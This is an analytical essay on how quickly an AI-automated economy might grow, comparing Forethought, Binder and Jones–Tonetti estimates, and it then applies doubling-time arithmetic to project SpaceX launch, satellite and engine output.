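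Certification also takes much longer than the tests themselves. Boeing's two newest 737 models needed nearly 1,500 test flights and more than 4,000 hours of testing on the ground and in the air. Four aircraft tested six hours a day would complete 4,000 hours in less than six months. The larger model, the 737-10, first flew in 2021 and was approved in October 2026. Flight tests were complete by mid-September, when Ortberg said only documentation remained, according to CAPA's *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9*. That last stage took about five weeks, and AI could probably have written Boeing's share of the documents in a day. The rest of the five years was largely spent resolving design questions and satisfying regulators, who had become much stricter after two 737 MAX crashes.

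As a factory ramps up, AI would save the most time where working out what to change takes longer than making the change. Suppose engineers need 20 rounds of corrections, each with a week to diagnose the fault and a week to make and test a new part. AI that found each fault in an hour would cut the total from 40 weeks to just over 20. Cutting it much further would require fewer rounds, faster tests or several corrections at once.

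How much time this saves overall depends on how long the factory takes to build. If a Western factory takes 24 months to build and another 18 to reach its planned rate, AI that removed three quarters of the ramp would cut the total from 42 months to 28.5, or by about a third. For a Chinese factory built in nine months with the same 18-month ramp, it would cut the total by half, from 27 months to 13.5.

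When Tesla's machines failed, the company was able to replace them with people within weeks because people can do almost any assembly job after a little training. To recover as quickly, a fully automated factory would need robots that are nearly as adaptable. Until such robots exist in large numbers, the fastest AI-run production ramps will probably still depend on hiring people.

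## Estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow

If robots could do every job in a factory, including building the next factory, growth would depend on how quickly machines can make more machines rather than on hiring people. Two detailed estimates put the doubling time of such an economy at about a year. Most economists expect growth of a few percent a year, mainly because they doubt that machines will soon be able to do all the work.

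### Machines that make machines

In these models, capital means machines, buildings and other lasting equipment. Suppose that each dollar of capital produces goods worth a dollars a year, that its owners invest a share s of those goods in new capital, and that a fraction d of the existing capital wears out each year. If there is always enough labour to run the new machines, capital grows at the rate

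g = s × a − d

and doubles every ln 2 / g years. For example, an invented group of robot factories worth $1 billion might produce $900 million of machinery and buildings a year and lose a tenth of its value to wear. If the owners invest everything, g is 0.8 a year and the group doubles every 10 months. If they invest only a fifth, g falls to 0.08 and doubling takes almost nine years. Investment is five times lower but the doubling time is ten times longer, because more than half of the investment now goes on replacing worn-out machines.

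New capital also takes time to start work. If the delay is L years, today's additions come from the smaller stock that existed L years ago, and the formula becomes

g = s × a × e^(−gL) − d

Since g appears on both sides of the equation, it has to be found by trial. With a delay of one year and full reinvestment, g is about 0.47 and the factories double every 18 months instead of every 10 months. Delays matter more as machines become more productive. Raising a from 0.9 to 1.8 would cut the doubling time from 10 months to five without a delay, but only from 18 months to 11 with a one-year delay.

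Today's factories need people, which keeps them from growing like this. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, human labour has always complemented machines, so a company that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of workers to operate them.

### Forethought's three stages

In the Forethought research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the title phrase to mean fast growth in physical output once robots build more robots and factories. They divide this growth into three stages and describe their whole analysis as rough.

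In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they work and improve the process across the whole factory. Forethought estimates that individual workers would become about twice as productive, better management would contribute another factor of three, and office workers moving to manual jobs would contribute another factor of two. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about ten.

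The factor of ten is probably too high for most factories in the short run. The first two gains may overlap, since good management partly consists of making workers productive. Multiplying the gains also assumes enough machines, floor space and parts for ten times the output. In a satellite plant where test chambers limit output, doubling the number of workers would help little. Some readers of the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that the estimate is too low, because the best workers may be many times better than average.

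In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast the number of robots could double. Both assume today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI to control it.

One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. (The note gives these figures in billions, which must be an error for trillions.) Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this time by a factor of two to four. It also expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of replacing human labour, and concludes that the doubling time would be about a year or less.

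Even before those adjustments, the doubling time is 17 months rather than two years, because new capital can start producing before the two years are over. Wear of 10 percent a year would lengthen it to 22 months. A larger problem is that the calculation leaves out the capital in the mines, power stations and roads that manufacturing depends on.

The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year, and would pay back a cost of $100,000 in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because the robots' earnings would also have to cover new factories, which would be very expensive to build in weeks. It then halves the result because AI would replace the engineers and managers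 whose salaries are part of a robot's present cost. Forethought rightly gives this method less weight, because robots' work would no longer be worth a human wage once they were plentiful.

Both methods assume that owners reinvest everything. In a comment on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson acknowledged that doubling would take five times as long if they reinvested only 20 percent, the share reinvested in today's economy.

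Forethought expects growth to speed up because robots should get cheaper as companies build more of them. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many. In other industries, costs have typically halved after production doubled between one and ten times. Forethought guesses one to five doublings for robots and uses three, the figure for the whole economy, as its middle case. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. An unlimited number of doublings would then fit into six years, so the pattern would have to end at some point.

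Very small machines would take over in the third stage. Forethought looks to animals for the fastest possible rate. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines that can rebuild an economy might manage days or weeks. This says little about how soon anyone could design such machines. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill also discussed the case for weekly doubling in a podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

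### Binder's input-output tables

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes the mines, power stations and roads that Forethought's manufacturing figures leave out. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives the full calculation in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

His main source is the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity needed to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s and, according to Binder, used it in 1945 to project America's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points.

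A hypothetical economy with two industries, one making materials and the other making machines, illustrates the calculation. Producing a dollar of materials a year uses up 20 cents of materials and requires $1.20 of machines. Producing a dollar of machines a year uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 50 cents of machines. A tenth of the machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy makes $100 million of machines a year. The machine industry needs $50 million of materials, so the materials industry has to produce $62.5 million, of which it uses $12.5 million itself. To produce this much, the materials industry needs $75 million of machines and the machine industry needs $50 million, for a total stock of $125 million. Replacing worn-out machines takes $12.5 million of the year's production and leaves $87.5 million for expansion. The stock therefore grows 70 percent a year, and the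 economy doubles in about a year.

An estimate based only on the machine industry would give a doubling time of less than five months, because it would leave out the 60 percent of machines that are in the materials industry. If poorer ore doubled the machines needed per dollar of materials, the economy would take 21 months to double.

Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries with the equation

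x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists each industry's output, A gives the inputs it uses up, D the goods that replace worn-out capital, and B the capital it needs per dollar of yearly output. He looks for the mix of industries that allows the largest g, named the Von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann.

With free labour and today's operating hours, the growth rate g is 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 14 months. The table converts Binder's growth rates to doubling times in months, and each row adds one complication.

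| Included in the model | Today's hours | Round the clock, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output consumed | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder thinks a fully automated economy would probably fall between the last two columns. The bottom row accounts for consumption, using a standard formula for how much people would choose to save, and this slows growth more than all the other complications combined. In his shorter article, Binder gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

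Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. If it replaced human work worth $30 an hour around the clock, it would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. This is hard to reconcile with *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where, assuming round-the-clock operation, making robot bodies and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Growth would still be very fast, but considerably slower than before.

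The result does not depend much on the country. Binder finds an average doubling time of 1.3 years using coarser data for 18 rich countries, leaving out two with unreliable figures. Germany is the slowest, at 1.8 years. He had no reliable figures for China, but in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* he expected China to be somewhat faster because its production uses more labour and less capital.

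### Getting from today's economy to the fastest mix

A doubling time of about a year applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output today, compared with 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing mix. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift to that mix with consumption held at its present level.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities are slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital. After full automation, their output takes 4.3 years to double at today's operating hours, or 2.4 years if everything runs around the clock. With half-year construction delays and half of output saved, utilities in the round-the-clock economy take 4.3 years to double the first time and another 2.3 years to double again.

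An economy that doubled every year from the start would be about 20 times its original size after 4.3 years, whereas energy output in Binder's model would only have doubled by then.

In the third part, Binder assumes different production methods and gets doubling times of four to eight months. Automated firms would not need offices for human staff, and they could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner or return to older methods. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but tied up less capital per tonne, which would be an advantage if labour were nearly free. These figures are less certain than the first set, since nobody has run a modern supply chain using a mixture of methods from different decades.

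### Construction time and scarce inputs

Construction delays slow growth in Binder's models but do not stop it. Even with an average delay of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, Binder gets a doubling time of 18 months with round-the-clock operation, before accounting for mining, fuel or consumption. He counts only about half of the construction time as delay because builders install materials gradually, so a two-year delay corresponds to about four years of building.

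The one-month equipment delay in Binder's summary looks optimistic. Tesla's Model 3 line took about nine months to go from 10 to 90 percent of its planned rate, and Boeing's 787 took years to recover. Binder's third part adds time for starting up complicated plants such as chip factories. But he bases those times on the fastest anyone has demonstrated, so a factory with the faults of an ordinary new product would take longer.

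Most minerals do little to slow growth in Binder's calculations because mining is a small part of the economy. He expects mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings. Copper would become difficult to mine once the economy reached about ten times its current size, when the remaining ore might contain only 0.15 percent copper, but aluminium could replace it in most wiring.

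Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Replacing fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18 with solar power and batteries, or to 17 with nuclear power. The solar figure is too optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that this was far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed.

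Another reader suggested that leading-edge chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed, but acknowledged that the tables might hide a shortage within a larger industry. They could also hide a shortage of germanium, which they group with other metals. A shortage of a cheap input is also easy to miss in a model that measures inputs in dollars.

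*GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, can include an input that cannot grow, such as land, but leaves it out by default. Binder's equation also has no such input, though he tests rising extraction costs separately. In both models, the economy can therefore grow without limit unless the user adds a constraint.

### Work that machines cannot do

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the economists' main argument for slow growth. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest one limits output, much as the slowest station limits a factory. Their formula is

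Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ, which is less than one, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If σ is 0.5 and there are two tasks, this simplifies to 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). With 100 units of each task, Y is 50. If machines made the first task unlimited, Y would rise only to 100.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data going back to 1950 and projected it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones and Tonetti call the results preliminary, and they estimated how many tasks firms automated in the past by asking ChatGPT. In an earlier version, from January, growth reached at least 5 percent in every scenario.

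Binder replies that workers whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that remain. In the two-task example, if the workers were split evenly at first and all then moved to the second task, its output would double to 200 and Y would also rise to 200, four times its original 50. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then AI could probably do the last tasks too. At one doubling a year, 20-fold growth takes a little over four years, which is a short time to retrain most of the workforce or automate the hardest jobs.

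The disagreement is therefore largely about when machines will be able to do everything. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once the last essential tasks are automated, and Binder accepts that slow-growth forecasts may be right if full automation never happens.

Several other papers discuss which tasks might remain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes checking AI's work as the last bottleneck, even if AI does 99 percent of everything else. By Binder's reasoning, that would still allow about 100-fold growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) concludes that human labour will remain necessary because some essential physical tasks resist automation, but it assumes that such tasks exist and does not show it.

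Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that companies would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas are spread evenly across all tasks. Coey also doubts that data from the past 40 years can capture what AI has begun to do in the past few. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, notes that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but expects automation to come sooner and growth therefore to be at least 30 percent. At 30 percent a year, the economy would double every 2.6 years.

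### Demand, law and politics

An automated economy's growth also depends on demand. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* responded to the idea that the economy might double every month by asking, "who is buying a car every other day?" Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is enough demand for at least three doublings, provided people can pay. If they lose their jobs to robots and have no other income, companies will have few customers for the extra goods.

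After that, demand would have to come from other sources, such as governments building weapons or owners building more factories to keep up with competitors. Another commenter pointed out that spending on an arms race has no limit. This is a reason to think very fast growth could continue, but in a world most people would not choose.

Binder expects regulation to slow the growth without stopping it, because a US state that banned the robots would lose business to its neighbours, and a country that did so would fall behind its rivals. This argument is plausible for factories that can move, but less so for ones that need large mines, ports or power stations, because few places have all of these and their governments could agree on rules. In its summary of an interview with Binder, Forethought describes annual doubling as the result "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation".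 The 2017 tables include what American firms spent on complying with that year's rules. But the third part of Binder's series assumes that permits take no time, so his fastest results depend on governments approving projects immediately.

### From a possible speed to a forecast

Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if it met certain conditions, but gives no probability that it will meet them. When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), he accepted that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible, but thought it showed "very little about its likelihood".

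Most professional forecasts are far lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. In every group, including the AI experts, the median forecast for American growth over the period they were asked about was 2.5 percent a year. At that rate output doubles every 28 years.

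Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that automation has to remove the vast majority of bottlenecks before growth speeds up. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), which discusses Jones's work, expects the effect on total growth to look modest for years and perhaps a couple of decades. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* found "no decisive evidence of transformation" across its 12 indicators.

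Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, are more open to fast growth. They review nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, to the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times faster. They take the idea seriously mainly because companies can add AI workers far more quickly than a population can grow, which is also the reasoning behind Binder's calculation.

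### What the models take from present data

| Model | Main figures from present or past data | Space industry figures |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | American manufacturing output and capital in 2022; wages; robot prices; cost trends in other industries | None |
| Binder | American input-output tables for 2017; capital stocks and wear; surveys of factory operating hours | No separate results |
| Jones and Tonetti | American output and productivity since 1950; ChatGPT's estimates of past automation | None |
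| GATE | World output, capital stock and capital's share of income | None |

The American tables in Binder's data include a small industry for guided missiles and space vehicles. That industry would be almost absent from his fastest-growing economy, because rockets and satellites do little to help build factories. In his model they are closer to consumer goods, which use resources that could have gone into making more machines.

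The output of space hardware could therefore grow much faster or slower than the economy as a whole, depending on how much the economy's owners want to launch. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* implies that the quickest way to get as much as possible of any product in the long run is to expand machinery, metals and construction first and switch to that product near the end. A government that wanted as many rockets as possible in 15 years might build very few in the first ten, and the number of launches in those years would not show how fast its industry was growing.

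## Projecting space hardware output from today's rates

To forecast space hardware output, start with a baseline, a goal and a doubling time. Two further inputs cover the start of an automated build-up: a delay before fast growth begins and a one-time jump in output, for example from converted plants. The time needed to reach the goal is then

years = D + T × log₂(G / (J × B))

where B is the baseline, G the goal, T the doubling time and D the delay, and J is how many times larger output becomes in the jump. The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings. The last step is to check, at each level of output along the way, whether something else would stop the growth first.

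The baseline, B, should be the output on the day fast growth begins. If transformative AI were ten years away and output doubled every four years until then, B would be 5.7 times today's level, and 2.5 of the doublings would already have happened. The examples here use today's output, as if the AI had already arrived.

### From 2,200 tonnes to a million

SpaceX launched about 2,200 tonnes in 2025, and its long-term goal is to launch a million tonnes a year, which is 455 times as much, or 8.8 doublings. The number of Starlink satellites built each year has doubled about every four years, and at that pace the increase would take 35 years. If output doubled every year, roughly what Binder and Forethought expect of an automated economy, it would take 8.8 years. If output doubled every six months, as American tank production did in the Second World War, it would take 4.4 years.

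Growth might also speed up as makers gain experience. If each doubling takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, n doublings take

T × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

If the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before (q = 0.8), 8.8 doublings take 4.3 years. This is close to the middle case in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, where the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the robot stock, since 0.8 cubed is about a half. Forethought's full range, in which the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the stock, gives 2.0 to 5.5 years.

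The later doublings in this scenario are hard to believe, since the ninth would take two months. At that pace, if factories took six months to build, output would double three times before a factory started today was ready, so builders would need seven times as much capacity under construction as was already running. If no doubling can take less than six months, the total time rises from 4.3 years to 5.4.

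The table adds a two-year delay, about the time needed to build a factory in a Western country, and then a tenfold jump.

| Doubling time | No delay or jump | Two-year delay | Delay and tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 35.3 years | 37.3 years | 24.0 years |
| One year | 8.8 years | 10.8 years | 7.5 years |
| Six months | 4.4 years | 6.4 years | 4.8 years |
| One year, then 80 percent of the previous one | 4.3 years | 6.3 years | 5.5 years |

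A tenfold jump replaces 3.3 doublings. In the last row it saves less than a year, because the calculation still begins with a one-year doubling and the jump removes only the short doublings at the end. If makers learned as much from the jump as from 3.3 ordinary doublings, the jump would remove the long doublings at the start instead, and the total would be 3.7 years.

It is easier to imagine scaling up satellite production than launches. Two converted car plants might assemble 22,000 tonnes of satellites a year, ten times the mass SpaceX launched in 2025. Launching them would take 220 fully loaded Starship flights, and no other industry has idle plants that could be converted to support those flights.

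### Checking the limits on the way

Growing output to a million tonnes would run into several limits that the formula leaves out. The table shows how far output could grow from 2,200 tonnes before reaching each limit, assuming 100 tonnes per flight.

| Limit | Starship flights a year | Tonnes a year | Doublings reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present American site approvals | 145 | 14,500 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 Raptors a year, with each vehicle flying ten times | 256 | 25,600 | 3.5 |
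| Approvals, if the FAA grants SpaceX's latest request | 576 | 57,600 | 4.7 |
| One new ship a day, with each flying ten times | 3,650 | 365,000 | 7.4 |

The figure of 145 comes from Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). SpaceX's request would raise the yearly limit at Starbase, its launch site in Texas, from 25 flights to 456. The FAA was still reviewing the request in October, according to *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year* (Wall, 2026).

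At one doubling a year, SpaceX would reach the present approvals in under three years and the requested ones in under five. Approvals are the easiest of these limits to raise, because a government can change them without building anything. *马斯克：2030年SpaceX星舰目标每天发射30次以上* (2026), a Chinese technology news item from IT之家, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in August that aims for 1,000 American launches and re-entries a year. If the government counts each Starship flight as both a launch and a re-entry, that goal would cover only 500 flights, or 50,000 tonnes a year.

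Chip supply could stop the growth of AI satellites at about the same point. After 5.5 doublings, at 100,000 tonnes a year, the satellites would need about 7.2 million processors annually.

### The same calculation for satellites and engines

SpaceX's goal of 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would require a million 100-kilowatt satellites annually, 8.1 doublings above Redmond's present rate of 3,640 a year. With the 250-kilowatt design that SpaceX showed in October, the goal is 6.8 doublings away, although each satellite would take more work to build.

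SpaceX has also asked regulators for permission to put up to a million satellites in orbit. Scientific American's *SpaceX plans to launch one million satellites* compares this with the roughly 14,000 active satellites of all owners, a difference of 6.2 doublings in the number in orbit. The production rate needed to maintain the constellation depends on how long the satellites last. With five-year lives, a constellation of a million needs 200,000 new satellites a year, which is 5.8 doublings above Redmond's rate. With three-year lives, it needs 333,000 a year, or 6.5 doublings.

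The number of new engines needed each year depends on how many times each one can fly. Launching a million tonnes a year would take 10,000 Starship flights, each using 39 engines. If the vehicles and their engines last ten flights, SpaceX needs 39,000 new Raptors a year, which is 300 times the 130 or so it needed in 2025, or 8.2 doublings. If they last 100 flights, it needs 3,900, or 4.9 doublings. If the Texas engine plant can make 1,000 a year, as planned, reaching 3,900 would take about two more doublings.

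SpaceX can reuse a rocket, but it has to build every tonne of satellites it launches, so satellite factories would probably have to grow more than engine factories.

### Which input changes the answer most

The base case for the next table has a one-year doubling time, a two-year delay and a tenfold jump, and it reaches a million tonnes in 7.5 years. Each row changes only one input.

| Input changed | Values tried | Years to reach the goal |
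|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,712 or 2,080 tonnes | 7.2 or 7.6 |
| Delay | Six months or four years | 6.0 or 9.5 |
| Jump | A hundredfold or none | 4.2 or 10.8 |
| Goal | 100,000 or ten million tonnes | 4.2 or 10.8 |
| Doubling time | Six months or four years | 4.8 or 24.0 |

The doubling time matters far more than any other input. The baseline barely matters, even though one value is the mass that the whole world launched in 2025 and the other is twice the 1,041 tonnes that SpaceX (2026) reported for the first half of 2026. Because the formula takes a logarithm, a baseline that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the answer by only one doubling. A larger error, such as using China's claimed satellite capacity instead of its launches, would remove about three doublings.

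This ranking changes if growth is fast. With a six-month doubling time, a two-year delay spans four doublings, so it matters as much as a 16-fold error in the baseline. The time needed to build the first factories therefore matters most if growth is very fast.

The hundredfold jump is an extreme case. It multiplies a tenfold gain from converted plants by the tenfold gain that Forethought expects when AI directs human workers. These gains overlap because the converted plants would need many of the same workers.

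SpaceX set its goal in gigawatts, so the tonnage required is uncertain. Its figure of a million tonnes a year assumes that each tonne of satellite carries 100 kilowatts of computing. Liao points out in *What Scale Can SpaceX’s Space-Based Compute Reach in Five Years?* that no spacecraft has demonstrated this. One scenario in Forethought's orbital computing study implies a lower figure, with 1,095 launches carrying four gigawatts. At 150 tonnes a launch, the payload in the study's cost estimates for reusable Starships, that is about 24 kilowatts per tonne. Launching 100 gigawatts a year would then take about four million tonnes, which is two more doublings of annual launch mass than a million tonnes would need.

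### Musk's targets and two launch forecasts

Musk's stated timetable is much faster than any of these scenarios. His nearest target is daily Starship flights in 2027 (Aviation Week, *Elon Musk Sees SpaceX Achieving Daily Starship Flights In 2027*, 2026). After four flights in 2026, reaching a daily rate by the end of 2027 would take 6.5 doublings, or one every two months. According to IT之家, Musk also wants more than 30 flights a day in 2030, about 11,000 a year.

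Reuse makes the first target less implausible than it looks from the growth rate alone, because thirty ships each flying once a month would provide a flight a day. Growth also starts from only four flights in 2026, so the first few doublings should be quick.

The payloads make the 2030 target harder to defend. Filling 11,000 flights would take about 1.1 million tonnes of payload, but Redmond builds only about 2,090 tonnes of satellites a year. Satellite output would have to double every 5.3 months for four years. Of the wartime industries that Denain and Rivière studied, only American synthetic rubber grew that fast, and it started from almost nothing. Dexter (2026), in *Илон Маск назвал цель Starship — 10 млн тонн грузов на орбите ежегодно*, reported that Musk had named an even larger goal earlier in August, ten million tonnes a year. Reaching it would take 12 doublings, to 4,000 times what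 Falcon 9 launches now.

In its investor prospectus, SpaceX was far more cautious than its chief executive, warning that the timing of the 100-gigawatt goal, and of the launch rate it requires, "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

Musk announced the 2030 target in reply to a post by Aaron Burnett, co-founder of Mach 33. According to IT之家, Burnett wrote that the FAA's most optimistic forecast is 385 American launches in 2030, while Mach 33's conservative model projects close to 940 by SpaceX alone. SpaceX made 170 launches in 2025, including Starship tests, so Burnett's figure implies a doubling every two years. Falcon launches grew at that pace from 2016 to 2023. Growth from 170 to 385 would mean doubling about every four years, and the American total for 2025 was higher than SpaceX's 170, so the FAA's figure implies a doubling time of more than four years.

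Burnett's forecast therefore requires SpaceX to return to a growth rate it has already sustained for seven years, without any new technology. Falcon launches fell slightly in the first half of 2026, though, so the growth would have to come from Starship. The forecast counts launches, so it is only a loose guide to mass. At the average Falcon load, 940 launches would carry 12,500 tonnes, compared with 94,000 tonnes if they were all full Starships.

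Sacra's *SpaceX at $15.5B/year growing 18% YoY* reports a nearer SpaceX target of more than 100 Starship flights a year by 2028. At 100 tonnes each, 100 flights would carry 10,000 tonnes a year, so the mass launched annually would have to double about every 16 months from its 2025 level. Sacra calculates that 20 Starship flights would match everything Falcon 9 launched in 2025. That is about right for full loads, but it would take more than 50 flights at the 43 tonnes or less that Starship carried on each of its first two orbital flights.

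Musk has also said that SpaceX could account for more than 95 percent of the world's payload mass once Starship flies often, as Sri (2026) reported for the investor site Stocktwits. The claim is less bold than it sounds, because all other launchers together put up about 500 tonnes in 2025. If they stayed at that level, SpaceX would reach a 95 percent share at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, the amount in the plan Sacra describes.

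### Forethought's scenarios and Liao's estimate

Forethought's orbital computing study gives the most detailed published scenarios that start from current Starship production. It assumes that transformative AI does not arrive and, by its own account, had few good anchors for the timing.

In the slow scenario, three factories each build one Starship every two months, and SpaceX has 18 ships by 2031. Each ship flies every six days:

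18 × 365 / 6 = 1,095 launches a year

In the fast scenario, four factories each build one ship a month. SpaceX has at least 48 ships by early 2028, each able to fly once a day, and the growing fleet makes more than 10,000 launches that year. By the end of 2030, up to 100 gigawatts of computing is in orbit.

The slow scenario's 18 ships a year look achievable, since that is less than four times the recent average of five. The fast scenario needs almost ten times that average within about 15 months, from a factory that raised its ship numbers by only four during the whole change to the current model. The fast scenario also has Starship delivering V3 satellites in 2026, and that part has happened. Starship delivered them in September, on a flight that SpaceX cut short for safety, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026).

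Both scenarios seem to assume that ships hardly ever wear out. In the middle case of Forethought's own cost estimates, a ship lasts ten flights. At that rate, 1,095 launches would use up 110 ships, not 18. Even if every ship lasted 100 flights, the highest figure in those estimates, 10,000 launches would use up 100 ships, twice the fleet in the fast scenario.

Payload is the larger problem. At 24 kilowatts per tonne, 100 gigawatts of satellites would weigh about four million tonnes. Launching them between 2028 and 2030 would take an average of 1.4 million tonnes a year, more than 600 times what the Redmond factory builds now. Forethought expects chips to become the limit before launches do and thinks other components are unlikely to be a major bottleneck, but nothing in the satellite industry's record supports expecting output to double nine times in so few years.

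The study also uses Falcon 9 as a precedent for building Starships faster, giving its production as about 25 rockets in 2020 and 165 in 2025. These figures are launch counts, and because SpaceX reuses its boosters, they measure only how many upper stages it built.

The newsletter writer Liao starts with satellites instead of rockets. If SpaceX built 5,000 computing satellites a year, each weighing a tonne and carrying 100 kilowatts, it would add half a gigawatt a year. Building 10,000 a year would add one gigawatt. After five years, the total in orbit would be 2.5 gigawatts at the lower rate and five at the higher. Liao considers this meaningful but too small to change the wider system.

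The starting level, 2.4 times the mass Redmond builds now, is reasonable, if a little high for a first year. But Liao's total assumes no growth afterwards. If production began at 5,000 tonnes and doubled every year, the five-year total would be 15.5 gigawatts instead of 2.5. If each tonne also carried only 24 kilowatts, the total would fall to 3.7 gigawatts, close to Liao's range again, because the two large errors would roughly cancel out.

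The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* reports that SpaceX's Bastrop factory is supposed to reach meaningful production volumes by the end of 2027. Its output by then will test the projection's starting level. Michigan Public (2026) quoted a specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who thought a 100-megawatt data centre in orbit was feasible, but "certainly not in three years".

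### How much present rates can tell us

One view is that today's production rates are a poor measure of what factories could make. SpaceX is by far the largest customer for its own rockets, and its payloads made up 87 percent of the mass it launched in the first half of 2026. The Primer Desk, in an analysis of the company's accounts, calls the launch business a captive logistics arm. Production therefore largely follows one company's plans. The Soviet Union built rockets at rates that SpaceX has only recently matched, and cut production when it needed fewer. Chinese manufacturers claim they could build about ten times as many satellites as China launches.

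The argument also depends on labour. According to Binder, the present economy consumes about four fifths of what it produces because there are too few workers for new factories. Machines that could do the work would remove that limit. By the same reasoning, Forethought expects the number of robots to double in about a year, although the most recent doubling took six years.

The opposing view is that production records are the only direct evidence of what this hardware requires. A satellite needs days of testing, a Starship needs 18,000 tiles, and an engine needs castings that take months to arrive, no matter who does the work. Strong demand does not always overcome these constraints. Airbus and the V-2 factory both had far more orders than they could fill.

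A weakness of the second view is that Airbus and the V-2 factory both depended on people to solve their problems. Supplier failures, rework and cautious investment held them back at least as much as physics did. The first view also has a weakness, because Binder's one-year doubling time also comes from production records, but for American industry in 2017, and these are very limited evidence about rockets. The choice is therefore between two sets of present data, one broad and one specific to space hardware.

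In Denain and Rivière's most comparable cases, demand shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, which gives a rough idea of how much demand alone could change growth. The number of Starlink satellites built has grown about 1.18-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives yearly growth of 1.7-fold to 2.6-fold, or doubling times of 16 and nine months. The 8.8 doublings to a million tonnes would take six to 12 years, plus the time to build the first factories, instead of 35 years.

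If this is even roughly right, a customer with unlimited money could get most of the speed-up without robots. But wartime booms lasted only a few years, and workers would probably run short before a boom could continue through nearly nine doublings. Automation would matter most once that happened.

Present rates give a good baseline for projecting output but a poor estimate of its doubling time, because no satellite factory has yet had plenty of launches, money and orders at once. The hours, parts and tests behind each unit show where growth is likely to stall.

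Starship may soon show whether launches or factories limit satellite output. If it flies often and SpaceX doubles its satellite tonnage within a year without changing the satellite model, the shortage of launches was probably holding the factory back. If rockets instead sit idle for lack of satellites, or keep flying with 26 V3s when there is room for 60, the satellites are probably hard to build quickly. If the claimed capacity of China's factories is real, they should reach full production within a year or two of getting cheap rockets and paid orders. Long waits for parts despite firm orders would suggest that it isn't.

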